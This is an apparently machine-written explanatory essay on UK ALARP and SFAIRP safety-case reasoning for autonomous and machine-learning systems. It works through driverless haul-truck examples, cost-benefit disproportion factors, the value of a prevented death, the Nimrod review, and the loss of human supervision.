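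Each step also needs a *side claim* to justify it. In the haul truck branch, the mine divides the risk according to the ways a person could get in front of a truck, so the side claim is that there are no other ways. A driver who climbs down from a broken-down water cart inside the fence would make that claim false. The GSN version contains the same assumption, which an author can record as a justification, but it is easier to overlook there.

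Neither notation makes the argument stronger. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion more likely without proving it, and a tidy diagram can still contain a bad inference.

### The order of measures

A mine that starts with flashing lights and warning signs may never ask whether anybody needs to walk on the road at all. British and Australian practice therefore puts the measures in order, and for the haul truck it would run roughly like this:

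1. Eliminate the hazard, for example by inspecting the road with a drone so that nobody has to walk there.
2. Separate people from trucks with fences and interlocked gates.
3. Engineer the truck to detect people and stop, and limit its speed.
4. Warn people with sirens, signs and training, and give them bright clothing.

The measures are in this order because those near the bottom depend more on people behaving as expected. A siren protects only those who hear it and move the right way. If the drone eliminates the inspection walk, nobody on that job has to respond to a warning.

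HSE recommends starting with the safest practicable option. The company adopts that option unless it can show that the option is not reasonably practicable, in which case it considers the next safest. HSE admits that the law contains no explicit general duty to record the options, but finds it hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is ALARP without referring to the options they discarded. The company must also check each option for new risks. For example, a fence that keeps walkers out could trap the driver of the broken-down water cart.

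For machinery in Europe, the standard ISO 12100 has a similar order: safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that autonomy makes this order harder to follow. A robot arm that is always slow and weak is safe by design but not very useful. One that slows down only when a person comes near can do more work, but its safety depends on a sensor and on software that interprets the scene. Commercial pressure therefore pushes designers towards measures lower in the order, whose safety is harder to demonstrate.

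Having several safety measures helps less than it may appear. Miller warns that two physically separate safety devices can still fail together because the same badly trained technician calibrated both. Miller also objects to treating the gaps in a barrier as random, because a barrier may work every time in one scenario and never in another. For example, the gate interlock stops the trucks whenever someone opens the gate, but it does not protect a worker who was already inside when the shift began.

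### Good practice as the starting point

For most hazards, other people have already decided what is reasonable, and HSE calls the result good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines it as those standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a duty holder applies them properly to a relevant case. The sources include approved codes of practice, HSE's own guidance, British and international standards, guidance from trade bodies, and unwritten practice if an industry has established it clearly enough. Approved codes have a special legal status. If a company is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant code, the court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

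HSE expects good practice as a minimum, and may accept it in place of some or all of the weighing of risk against sacrifice. For example, a mine operator that fits a standard emergency stop in the standard way does not need to calculate how many lives it would save. An operator that uses its own method has to show that the risk is no greater than it would be under the standard. A company compares equipment already in use with current good practice and brings it up to that level so far as is reasonably practicable.

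The benchmark, like the duty itself, changes with technology and knowledge. HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means something above the legal minimum, but tells inspectors they may ask whether one company's best practice has become good practice for everyone. If one mine replaces all its roadside inspections with drones, its competitors should expect inspectors to ask whether this is now good practice. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

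When an accident could harm many people and the code only partly covers the situation, HSE wants the company to ask what else would reduce the risk and to do whatever is reasonably practicable. Autonomous systems are often in this position. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues found few standards for autonomous systems and machine learning, and those they found were generally unproven in practice. A company could comply with all of them and still not know whether together they covered what matters. Standards published since then are backed by little accident experience, so the company has to do more of the reasoning itself.

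### Starting from safety requirements

Two research teams have worked out what that reasoning might look like when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data. Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. They had two fairly modest machines in mind, a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which the laboratory had sponsored earlier, examines which safety arguments people can and cannot make about such systems.

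"The system is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the templates replace it with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements, at deployment and afterwards. This replacement is legitimate only if a system that meets the requirements is safe, so a side claim has to establish three things about the requirements.

The requirements must be *well-defined*. A driver understands "always yield to traffic on the left", but no one can specify in advance every camera image that shows traffic on the left. Engineers also cannot trace the rule to a particular part of a neural network. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most detailed requirements. On this view, an image labelled with a box around only half a car is a badly written requirement.

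The safety requirements must be *complete*, covering every hazardous situation found in the hazard analysis as well as the relevant law and policy. They must also be *valid*, which means that satisfying them makes the risk both tolerable and ALARP. The skeleton divides the ALARP part into two claims, that the team has identified all potential controls (claim 3) and that it has adopted the practicable ones (claim 4). Tolerability is claim 5.

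The templates describe in detail a control called a safety monitor, a simpler device that watches the learned component and takes over when something looks wrong. It can check the surroundings for conditions such as bad weather, the component's internal state for signs of stress, or its outputs for behaviour outside set limits. Engineers then need to place less trust in the learned component. But a monitor that checks only outputs will miss a wrong answer that stays within the limits. If the haul truck's network wrongly reports an empty road, for example, the monitor will not react, because an empty road is normal.

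The templates also list *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, with possible answers to each. Some were collected at two expert workshops in 2020. If the team cannot find a workable control, for instance, it might fundamentally redesign the system or restrict where it operates. If the doubt is that nobody can identify every hazardous event, the templates suggest simulating possible accident sequences, which will find some of the missing events but cannot show that none remain.

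### Asking first whether to use a learned model

The Adelard templates start from a system that contains machine learning. Adler and Klaes, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, start one step earlier. Their structure came out of ExamAI, a project on how to test and audit AI, and it addresses a gap in the usual standards for safety software. These standards assign each safety function an integrity level and then prescribe measures from a table, but the tables contain none for learned models. The strictest level also allows a function to fail on only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 of the occasions when it is needed, whereas Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

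In place of a table, they propose that the developer argue three things:

- it has avoided learned models as far as reasonably practicable;
- it has limited the consequences of their failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks;
- it has reduced the probability of each critical failure as far as reasonably practicable, and the result also meets a target rate.

This applies the order of measures to the learned model itself, as if the model were the hazard. At the mine, the first question would be whether conventional technology could do the job. Radio tags on every worker's helmet might be enough, but they wouldn't detect a visitor without one. If the mine also needs a learned detector, the next question is what happens when it fails. Suppose it misses 1 person in 1,000, and a radar check misses 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same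 person 1 time in 100,000. But if the detector misses people only in dust so thick that the radar misses them too, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000, the same as without the radar.

The last item combines two tests, and both are necessary because a developer can pass one and fail the other, as with the two taxi fleets. Testing on fresh data helps show that the model meets the target rate, while the evidence that the developer did everything reasonable comes mostly from how they specified, built and analysed the model.

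Adler and Klaes also show how an assumption deep in the argument can lead to a rule on site. An infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, so the argument depends on their clothing letting enough heat through, and the operator may have to restrict what people wear. To support claim 6, the developer attaches a measurable indicator to each important assumption and monitors it after deployment. If the trucks begin to encounter people in heavily insulated jackets, the indicator should show this before an accident happens.

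The weakness of this approach is that the argument is hard to judge. When Adler and Klaes discussed it with industry, insurers and standards bodies, they found no objective criteria for accepting such a case, so two auditors could read the same argument and disagree. Few people know both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers do not like to reveal how their components work. A checklist is quicker and cheaper, but nobody yet knows what it should include for a learned component.

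### When the conclusion comes first

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished not long before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the Review's executive summary, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

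Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the ministry had outsourced the whole job to the manufacturer. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few there knew that the document existed. It left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. The fatal hazard was therefore apparently on the list. The work on measures (claims 3 and 4) failed, and a longer list of hazards would not have helped.

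Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the fault lies partly in the method. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is the best-known critique. Her main objection is confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She also objects that companies write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer change anything. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that systems are safe but do little to make them safe, and gives the Nimrod as her example.

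The objection about bias is hard to dismiss. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. GSN may make the bias worse, because the author starts by writing the desired conclusion at the top of the page. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". In a SFAIRP argument, the risk of bias is greatest where an engineer has to justify omitting a safety measure, because the employer would usually like to save the money.

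Some of the other objections are weaker. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry but reject the premise that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed her paper, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore work was dangerous long before Britain introduced them there in response to the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. Defenders of safety cases also lack strong data, because hardly anyone has tested whether they reduce accidents.

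Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. Hawkins goes further by requiring the writers to record the serious challenges to a claim each time they divide it. Some challenges, called rebuttals, are evidence that the claim is false. Others undercut the claim by showing that the evidence does not support it. The writers must then disprove the challenge, change the system or the argument, supply a confidence or operational argument, or arrange to monitor for the problem in service.

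Hawkins demonstrates this on an insulin pump whose hazard log lists three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. One challenge is that the log may be incomplete. It is, because some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. The people writing the safety argument add this hazard and a new claim about it, and set up a way for users to report others. They also record the challenges they have answered, so readers can see what they considered. A weakness is that they choose their own challenges, and may choose easy ones if they are already convinced that the pump is safe.

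Hawkins therefore also requires an independent review, at several points during development if necessary. The Review records that the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, yet the document was still riddled with errors. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, with little attention to whether the argument was right. An outside reviewer of the haul truck would do better to stand by the road on a wet day and check how far away the truck can detect a person. According to DE&S, the British defence procurement body, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority after the inquiry to regulate its aviation independently.

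## How is it decided that a further measure is not required?

A company that rejects a measure because of its cost has to record why that cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Usually, comparing the system with good practice is enough to decide whether a measure is required. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors use formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) also puts good practice before formal analysis for robots on nuclear sites. Developers of autonomous systems have little good practice to follow, so they will need formal analysis more often than other engineers, and they will usually have poorer data for it.

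In its simplest form, the company may refuse a measure only if

*C* > *F* × Δ*N* × *V*

Here *C* is the cost of the measure, Δ*N* is the expected number of deaths it would prevent over its lifetime, *V* is the value placed on preventing one death, and *F* is the disproportion factor. If *F* were 1, this would be an ordinary cost-benefit test, and the company could refuse any measure whose cost exceeded its benefit. With a larger *F*, it must pay for some measures that fail the ordinary test.

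### Where V and F come from

Economists derive *V* from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £24 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2.4 million to prevent one expected death.

In 2001 HSE used a benchmark of about £1 million for the value of preventing a death, taken from the appraisal of road schemes. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, adjusts this for inflation to about £2.5 million and treats the result as a minimum. Railway companies also use the transport department's value, according to ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), the rail regulator's guidance to its inspectors. HSE's *Cost Benefit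 Analysis (CBA) checklist* doubles the value for deaths from cancer.

*F* has a weaker basis because, as HSE points out, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures it submitted to the 1987 Sizewell B power station inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The inspectors of other major hazards use similar rules of thumb, and the checklist describes a factor above 10 as unlikely.

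The factor rises with the risk because Lord Justice Tucker, who sat with Asquith in the Edwards case, said that cost should count for less as the risk grows. HSE adds the practical reason that estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise, and a mistake kills more people where the risk is high.

Other bodies are stricter. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 unless a company has already established its own. Ireland's utilities regulator lets a company refuse a measure only if the cost is at least twice the benefit, and requires a robust justification if the cost is less than 10 times the benefit. These figures are conventions, and a British court could choose a different one.

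### A sensor for the haul trucks

Suppose a mine could fit an extra sensor to its fleet of driverless haul trucks for £1.2 million. The sensor would last ten years and cut expected deaths from 0.02 to 0.008 a year, preventing 0.12 deaths over its lifetime. With *V* at £2.4 million, the benefit is £288,000, so the cost is about 4.2 times the benefit.

| Disproportion factor | Most the mine must spend | Result |
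|---|---|---|
| 1 | £288,000 | May refuse |
| 3 | £864,000 | May refuse |
| 10 | £2.88 million | Must fit the sensor |

The mine would probably choose a factor of 3, the Sizewell figure for workers, but that may be too low if few people share the risk. If 200 workers share it equally, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by a truck in a year. If only 20 people work near the trucks, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is the tolerability limit for workers. A factor near the bottom of the range would then be hard to defend, although the formula gives the same benefit in both cases.

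The simple formula also leaves out injuries, which the mine has to include. On the railways, ORR counts a major injury as a tenth of a death. If the mine used that weighting and the sensor prevented ten major injuries for every death, the benefit would double to £576,000. Even with *F* at 3, the mine would then have to spend up to £1.73 million and could not refuse the sensor.

HSE lets a company count the cost of installation, training, maintenance and necessary shutdowns, but not of a luxury version of the measure. The company must also subtract any savings. If fewer collisions saved £40,000 a year in repairs, the sensor's net cost would fall to £800,000, and the mine would have to fit it at a factor of 3. HSE does not consider whether the company can afford the measure.

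Discounting future benefits makes little difference here. HSE allows a rate of at most 1.5% a year for safety benefits, which reduces £288,000 to about £266,000. The rate for future costs is at least 3.5%, so discounting can favour a measure whose costs come late.

Uncertainty in the inputs matters much more. According to the checklist, some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If they are, a company that has not used cautious figures cannot convincingly refuse a measure whose cost only just exceeds the limit. The sensor's ratio of 4.2 exceeds an *F* of 3 by only about 40%, so the mine's refusal looks weak. If the sensor would prevent 0.36 deaths, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the mine must fit it. If it would prevent only 0.04, the ratio rises to 12.5 and the mine may refuse even with an *F* of 10. Both estimates cover only the hazards the mine has identified.

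The mine could run trials to narrow the range, but these would cost money too. Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), observe that millions of miles of real-world testing would be impracticable in both money and time. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP* (2013), discuss how to balance spending on better estimates against spending on safety. They found no consensus on whether to use the expected risk or the worst plausible one, a choice that could determine whether the sensor is required.

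### Why the calculation does not decide the matter

HSE says a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument for an ALARP decision. A company also cannot use one to escape a specific legal duty, excuse plainly poor engineering or justify an intolerable risk. The calculation shows which assumptions matter, but a person still has to judge whether those assumptions are good enough.

In one of UKOPA's invented examples, twice-weekly patrols of a suburban pipeline would cost 4.1 times their benefit, almost the same ratio as the sensor. UKOPA concludes that the pipeline is not yet ALARP, because 4.1 is well below its factor of 10. In another, protective slabs over a rural pipeline have a ratio of 10.1. UKOPA calls this borderline because it is just above the factor, and tells the operator to check that every assumption errs towards safety before rejecting the slabs. Replacing the pipe with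 a thicker one has a ratio of 24.9, which UKOPA treats as grossly disproportionate.

When nobody can estimate the benefit well enough to calculate a ratio, the guide applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is not a sufficient reason to do nothing. This matters for a learned component whose failures are hard to predict, since a developer might otherwise refuse a measure because its benefit is unknown.

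The railway industry has long experience of these calculations, but ORR said in a follow-up letter that its 2025 review had found room for businesses to assess the costs and benefits of safety measures more consistently. The industry has since updated its guidance and its calculation tool.

### Is gross disproportion good economics?

Economists have reason to object to any factor above 1. In *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) explain that conventional cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety improvement only if it costs no more than its benefits are worth, while some regulators interpret ALARP as requiring improvements that cost substantially more. They call this conflict "apparent" and try to resolve it.

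The objection is that with *F* at 10, a mine might have to spend £24 million to prevent one death, when the same money would prevent ten if spent on road schemes at £2.4 million per death. But a mine that decides against a sensor does not normally give the savings to the highways department, so its decision would not normally prevent those ten deaths. The workers also bear the risk while the company takes the profit, which is a good reason to ask the company to spend more than a government would from taxes.

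A factor above 1 also makes sense as a margin for error, and HSE partly justifies it that way, but this justification weakens as the evidence improves. If a mine's operator had excellent data and had already used cautious values, a factor of 10 would allow for the same uncertainty twice. The law would still require the operator to favour safety, but the operator could reasonably argue for a smaller factor.

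### The dispute over the value of a prevented death

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, has argued for years that *V* is far too low. *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (Thomas and Waddington, 2019) traces the official figure to a 1997 survey of 167 people. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a report by the transport laboratory TRL, confirms that the method of measuring willingness to pay has not changed since then.

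The critics clearly reject the official value, but they agree much less on what should replace it. *Research review shows that nuclear safety is valued too low* (2017) reports a review by Thomas and Ian Waddington, which suggested £16 million to £22 million when the official figure was £1.83 million. Two years later, the University of Bristol's *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life* announced a paper in which Thomas again called the official value invalid. The London Economic reported that paper's alternative as £8.59 million. Chilton, Covey and colleagues, including Jones-Lee, answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'* (2015). The official value's reliance on a small, old survey is a real weakness, but it does not establish that the right value is several times higher.

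The sensor costs £10 million for each death it would prevent. If *V* were £8.59 million, a disproportion factor of 2 would require the mine to fit it. If *V* were £16 million, the sensor would pass a cost-benefit test without a disproportion factor.

The decision depends on *F* multiplied by *V*. With *V* at £2.4 million and *F* at 3, the mine must spend up to £7.2 million per death prevented, which is less than Thomas's lower figure for *V* before any factor is applied. With *F* at 10, it must spend up to £24 million, which is more than his highest figure. Anyone who raises *V* should therefore reconsider *F*, especially if *F* was set high partly because *V* was in doubt.

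### One measure at a time, or all together?

Suppose the mine could also give every worker a radio tag that stops nearby trucks. The tags would cost £200,000 over ten years and, alone, would cut expected deaths from 0.02 to 0.01 a year. With both the tags and the sensor, expected deaths would fall to 0.006 a year.

| Comparison | Extra cost | Deaths prevented in ten years | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
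| Tags, compared with neither | £200,000 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Sensor, compared with neither | £1.2 million | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Both, compared with neither | £1.4 million | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| Sensor, once workers have tags | £1.2 million | 0.04 | 12.5 |

The tags are worth buying whatever the value of *F*. With *F* at 10, the sensor is also worth buying if the mine considers it alone or as part of the package, but not if the workers already have tags.

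HSE tells companies to compare each option with the present situation, then adopt the option or combination that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. Read literally, this requires the mine to adopt both measures if it considers them together. If it buys the tags this year and considers the sensor next year, the present situation already includes the tags and the mine may refuse the sensor, although the workers' safety should not depend on the timing of the purchases.

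Menon and colleagues use a stricter test that compares whole designs. They call a design ALARP if no other design is safer and either cheaper or worth its extra cost after allowing for disproportion. By this test, the tags alone are enough, because nothing else reduces the remaining risk at a proportionate cost. This method seems better because it gives the same answer whatever the order. It also stops a company from rejecting a cheap, useful measure by bundling it into an expensive package.

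Their test still needs a complete set of sensible designs to compare. Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Selvik (2020), in *On the importance of systems thinking when using the ALARP principle*, warn that judging each measure in isolation can miss relevant costs, benefits and uncertainties, which may lead to less safety than intended or too much spending. Judging the tags and sensor separately could lead to either mistake, because their separate benefits add up to 0.22 deaths prevented, but together they prevent only 0.14.

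### Small risks that add up

Hazard logs encourage the same mistake with risks. Menon and colleagues examined safety arguments from several industries and found that companies commonly claim a system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP, typically without justifying this inference. The inference can fail for several reasons.

HSE requires a company to count every benefit of a measure, including those that concern other types of accident. If the sensor's benefit came equally from 12 separate hazards, it would prevent only 0.01 deaths from each, a benefit of £24,000. The sensor costs 50 times that, so an engineer who assessed each hazard in the log separately would reject it every time. When the benefits are added together, the ratio of cost to benefit remains 4.2.

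Another reason is that hazards interact. Menon and colleagues note that on a submarine, a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning. They also point out that several hazards may rely on the same operator as a safeguard, who may be unable to attend to them all when they occur together. Suppliers can create similar problems if each makes only its own component ALARP, as when an oversensitive detector causes needless braking.

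The remaining risks also have to be added together before they are compared with the tolerability limit. If the most exposed worker faces a 1 in a million chance of death each year from each hazard in the log, each risk is broadly acceptable on its own. But with 200 such hazards the total is about 1 in 5,000, and with 2,000 it is about 1 in 500, twice the limit for workers. For this reason, UKOPA compares the cumulative risk from all hazards with the limits.

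Automotive standards differ on whether developers should add up the risks from individual hazards. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require calculating the vehicle's total risk, and manufacturers usually treat hazards one by one. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, strongly recommends adding the risks together. A developer that follows only ISO 26262 may therefore have a good argument for its decision on each hazard without knowing whether the vehicle's total risk is tolerable.

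### Does delay count as a cost?

Extra safety work can delay a useful system. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes this trade-off for complex engineering models, where too much pessimism blocks technology that could benefit society and too much optimism risks catastrophic failures. A developer of driverless vehicles might go further and argue that people will die while it waits for a better sensor.

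HSE counts production lost through a delay as a cost. If the production is only postponed, as with oil left in the field and often with ore left in a mine, the company may count little more than the interest and any extra operating costs. A taxi company cannot sell missed journeys later, so it has a stronger case for counting its lost income. Neither the mining company nor the taxi company may include inconvenience to its customers, because the cost must fall on the duty holder.

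Deaths during the delay belong on the safety side of the comparison. Suppose the mine's present trucks, with human drivers, kill 0.05 people a year, and the driverless fleet without the sensor would kill 0.02. Waiting six months for the sensor would then lead to 0.015 additional expected deaths. The mine should therefore start now, but it should still fit the sensor when it arrives, because the sensor would prevent 0.12 deaths over its life. Menon and colleagues accept a similar exchange, in which a system carries more risk for a short time to achieve a lower risk over the rest of its life.

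HSE accepts that a measure may be reasonably practicable on a new plant but not on an existing one, because adding it later costs more. A company could therefore deploy without a sensor, then refuse to add it because of the higher cost. To prevent this, before the first truck runs, the safety argument should commit the company to installing the sensor later, with a date and a price.

The case for early deployment is much weaker if the system is not yet safer than what it replaces. Some supporters accept more deaths now in exchange for faster development and fewer deaths later. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reply that this moves risk from future road users onto present ones, for a benefit that may never arrive. SFAIRP gives little support to this exchange, because a company has to protect the people its work endangers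 today and would struggle to estimate a credible Δ*N* for the lives a later product might save.

### Software and the size of the fleet

A sensor has to be bought for each truck, but a software improvement costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a better pedestrian detector costs £3 million to write and test, would prevent one death per 100,000 vehicle-years, and would stay in use for five years. For a company with 1,000 vehicles, it would prevent 0.05 deaths and cost 25 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate. For a company with 100,000 vehicles, it would prevent five deaths and cost a quarter of its benefit, so it would obviously be worthwhile.

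For software, the only sensible cost is that of the whole project, and the company has to compare it with the benefit to every vehicle that will use the software. This does not conflict with ORR's rule, which tells railway companies to judge disproportion for each activity or piece of equipment. The rule keeps costs and benefits on the same scale, so that an operator cannot reject a guard for one machine by adding up the cost of guards for all its machines.

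Menon and colleagues similarly point out that a tool for checking software for errors may be too expensive for one system but worth buying for several. If a developer supplies 20 mines, each mine's operator could truthfully say that the new detector is too expensive for its own few trucks, but the developer could not, because it can spread the cost over all 20. A safety argument that considers only the operator's costs would leave the detector out, which is a good reason for laws such as Australia's to place duties on designers and suppliers too.

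Even so, a pedestrian faces the same danger from a vehicle in the small fleet as from one in the large fleet, but has less legal protection. The small company can justify omitting a measure because it has few vehicles, though not because it lacks money. If it plans to grow, it should at least count the vehicles it expects to run during the software's lifetime.

A fault in shared software also affects every vehicle at once. Koopman and Widen point out that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. HSE believes that the judgement of gross disproportion should reflect society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A bad update might kill ten people in ten crashes on the same afternoon, which fits neither description exactly. The public would surely react much as it would to a single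 disaster, so a company should use a larger disproportion factor for measures that prevent these failures, such as releasing updates to a few vehicles first.

### Too strict and too lax

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object that ALARP may be too rigorous for new technology, too lax, or both. It is more rigorous than requiring the absence of unreasonable risk because a developer must reduce even a reasonable risk further if practicable. It can be too lax because there may be no practicable way to reduce a new technology's risk to a level that the people affected would accept.

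The objection that the test is too strict is the weaker one. A company can refuse any measure that is expensive enough, and it knows the most it must spend once it has defended its values of *F* and *V*. In their paper on net risk, Koopman and Widen themselves find ALARP and absence of unreasonable risk more alike in practice than they look. Under both, regulators tend to ask whether the company could or should have reduced a particular risk further.

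The objection that comparing costs with benefits is too lax is serious. Suppose an immature truck controller kills 0.5 people a year among 100 workers, and the only remedy is a complete redesign that would cost £400 million and prevent 4.9 deaths over ten years. The cost is about 34 times the benefit of roughly £11.8 million, so the mine may refuse the redesign even with *F* at 10, leaving each worker with a 1 in 200 chance of being killed every year. The problem is worse for small early fleets, because each improvement prevents few deaths and so looks expensive.

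The usual reply is based on the tolerability limit for workers. A risk of 1 in 200 is five times that limit, so the mine must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the redesign costs. The mine could also put human drivers back in the trucks, and the comparison has to include this further measure.

A company may argue that its business depends on driverless operation. HSE accepts that it could not reject a design if doing so would prevent an undertaking that is essentially dependent on it, and would then ask only how to make the design's risks ALARP. It expects such cases to be rare. A mine would struggle to make this argument because its business is moving ore, which trucks with drivers can do. A firm that sells only self-driving software has a better argument, and for that firm the tolerability limit may be the only basis for stopping a dangerous product.

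### Who sets the limit for a new kind of machine?

The mine can use the existing risk limit for workers. On public roads, the existing limit for the public is too loose to be useful, because the risk from ordinary driving is already well below it. Somebody therefore has to choose a new limit, and the standards that Koopman and Widen survey differ on who that should be.

| Source | Who decides what is acceptable |
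|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Society, through its moral concepts |
| UL 4600 | The author of the safety case |
| *Safety First for Automated Driving*, an industry white paper | The developer, subject to legal and social criteria |
| MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard | A named risk acceptance authority |

Koopman and Widen think the white paper gives developers too much say, and the same worry applies to UL 4600, because the person who writes a safety case usually works for the developer. Appealing to society's moral concepts avoids that conflict of interest but doesn't give engineers a numerical target. The military approach at least makes an identified authority accountable for the decision, but that authority may want the weapon urgently, and soldiers accept risks that pedestrians have not agreed to.

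A survey of the public by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that a driverless car might be tolerable if it were four to five times as safe as a human driver, and would be broadly acceptable if it were a hundred times as safe. A regulator that made the first figure a minimum would ban vehicles twice as safe as the drivers they replace. People's answers may also change once they have used the vehicles, or once one of the vehicles has killed somebody.

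A public authority that can be held to account and does not profit from the machine is best placed to set the limit. Britain's transport department has in effect taken on this task for driverless vehicles with its "careful and competent driver" standard, although it declined to attach a number. If no authority has considered a machine, its developer has to propose and justify a limit. The developer should do this before it has any test results, and get the regulator's agreement, because a limit chosen afterwards is likely to be one the machine already meets.

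## What changes when no human is supervising?

The maker of an ordinary bus can argue that its brakes are good enough for wet roads and leave floods to the driver. Safety arguments for conventional vehicles routinely rely on people in this way, usually without listing them as a safety measure, so the reliance is easy to overlook until a company removes the driver.

During its trials, the shuttle between the station and the hospital carries an attendant. The hazard log may credit the attendant only with pressing the stop button, but a good attendant also:

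- notices that fog has come down and the shuttle has left its operational design domain;
- improvises when a fallen branch blocks the route;
- sees that stopping here would block the ambulance entrance;
- obeys informal instructions, such as a paramedic waving traffic back.

Before the attendant leaves, the company needs a claim, backed by evidence, that the shuttle or someone elsewhere can do each of these jobs in time, or that the risk is ALARP if nobody does it.

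### Controllability without a driver

The automotive standard ISO 26262 explicitly relies on a driver. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could injure someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm) and controllability (how easily people could still avoid the harm). Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. In the standard's guidance, a controllability rating of C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means fewer than 90%.

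Suppose a fault makes the steering pull gently to one side. The result could be fatal and the car is nearly always in motion, so severity and exposure get the highest ratings. Almost any driver would correct the steering, so controllability is rated C1 and the integrity level is B. Without a driver, the same fault is rated C3 and the level rises to D.

Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. A developer could rate every event C3, which is cautious but treats a slow drift and a sudden swerve alike. The developer could instead count on other road users to get out of the way, but someone in a wheelchair may be unable to. Crediting a backup computer that detects the drift and stops the car would be premature, because engineers are supposed to rate the hazard before counting the system's own safety mechanisms. It seems best to rate the event C3 and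 count the backup computer later, as a safety measure that needs its own evidence.

Changing the rating does not fix a deeper problem with how ISO 26262 defines a hazard. The standard covers only potential sources of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or a departure from the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards that arise from incomplete requirements or the limits of sensors and software, but it still assumes that developers can complete the specification well enough before release.

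### The duties a driver used to perform

Koopman and Widen argue that definitions of safety based on identified hazards and human supervision are no longer enough. A safety case applies only to a given environment, and engineers have often relied on an operator to keep the system within it. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. An autonomous vehicle has to enforce its own limits, both by refusing to start a journey outside them and by responding acceptably if a cloudburst puts it outside them mid-journey.

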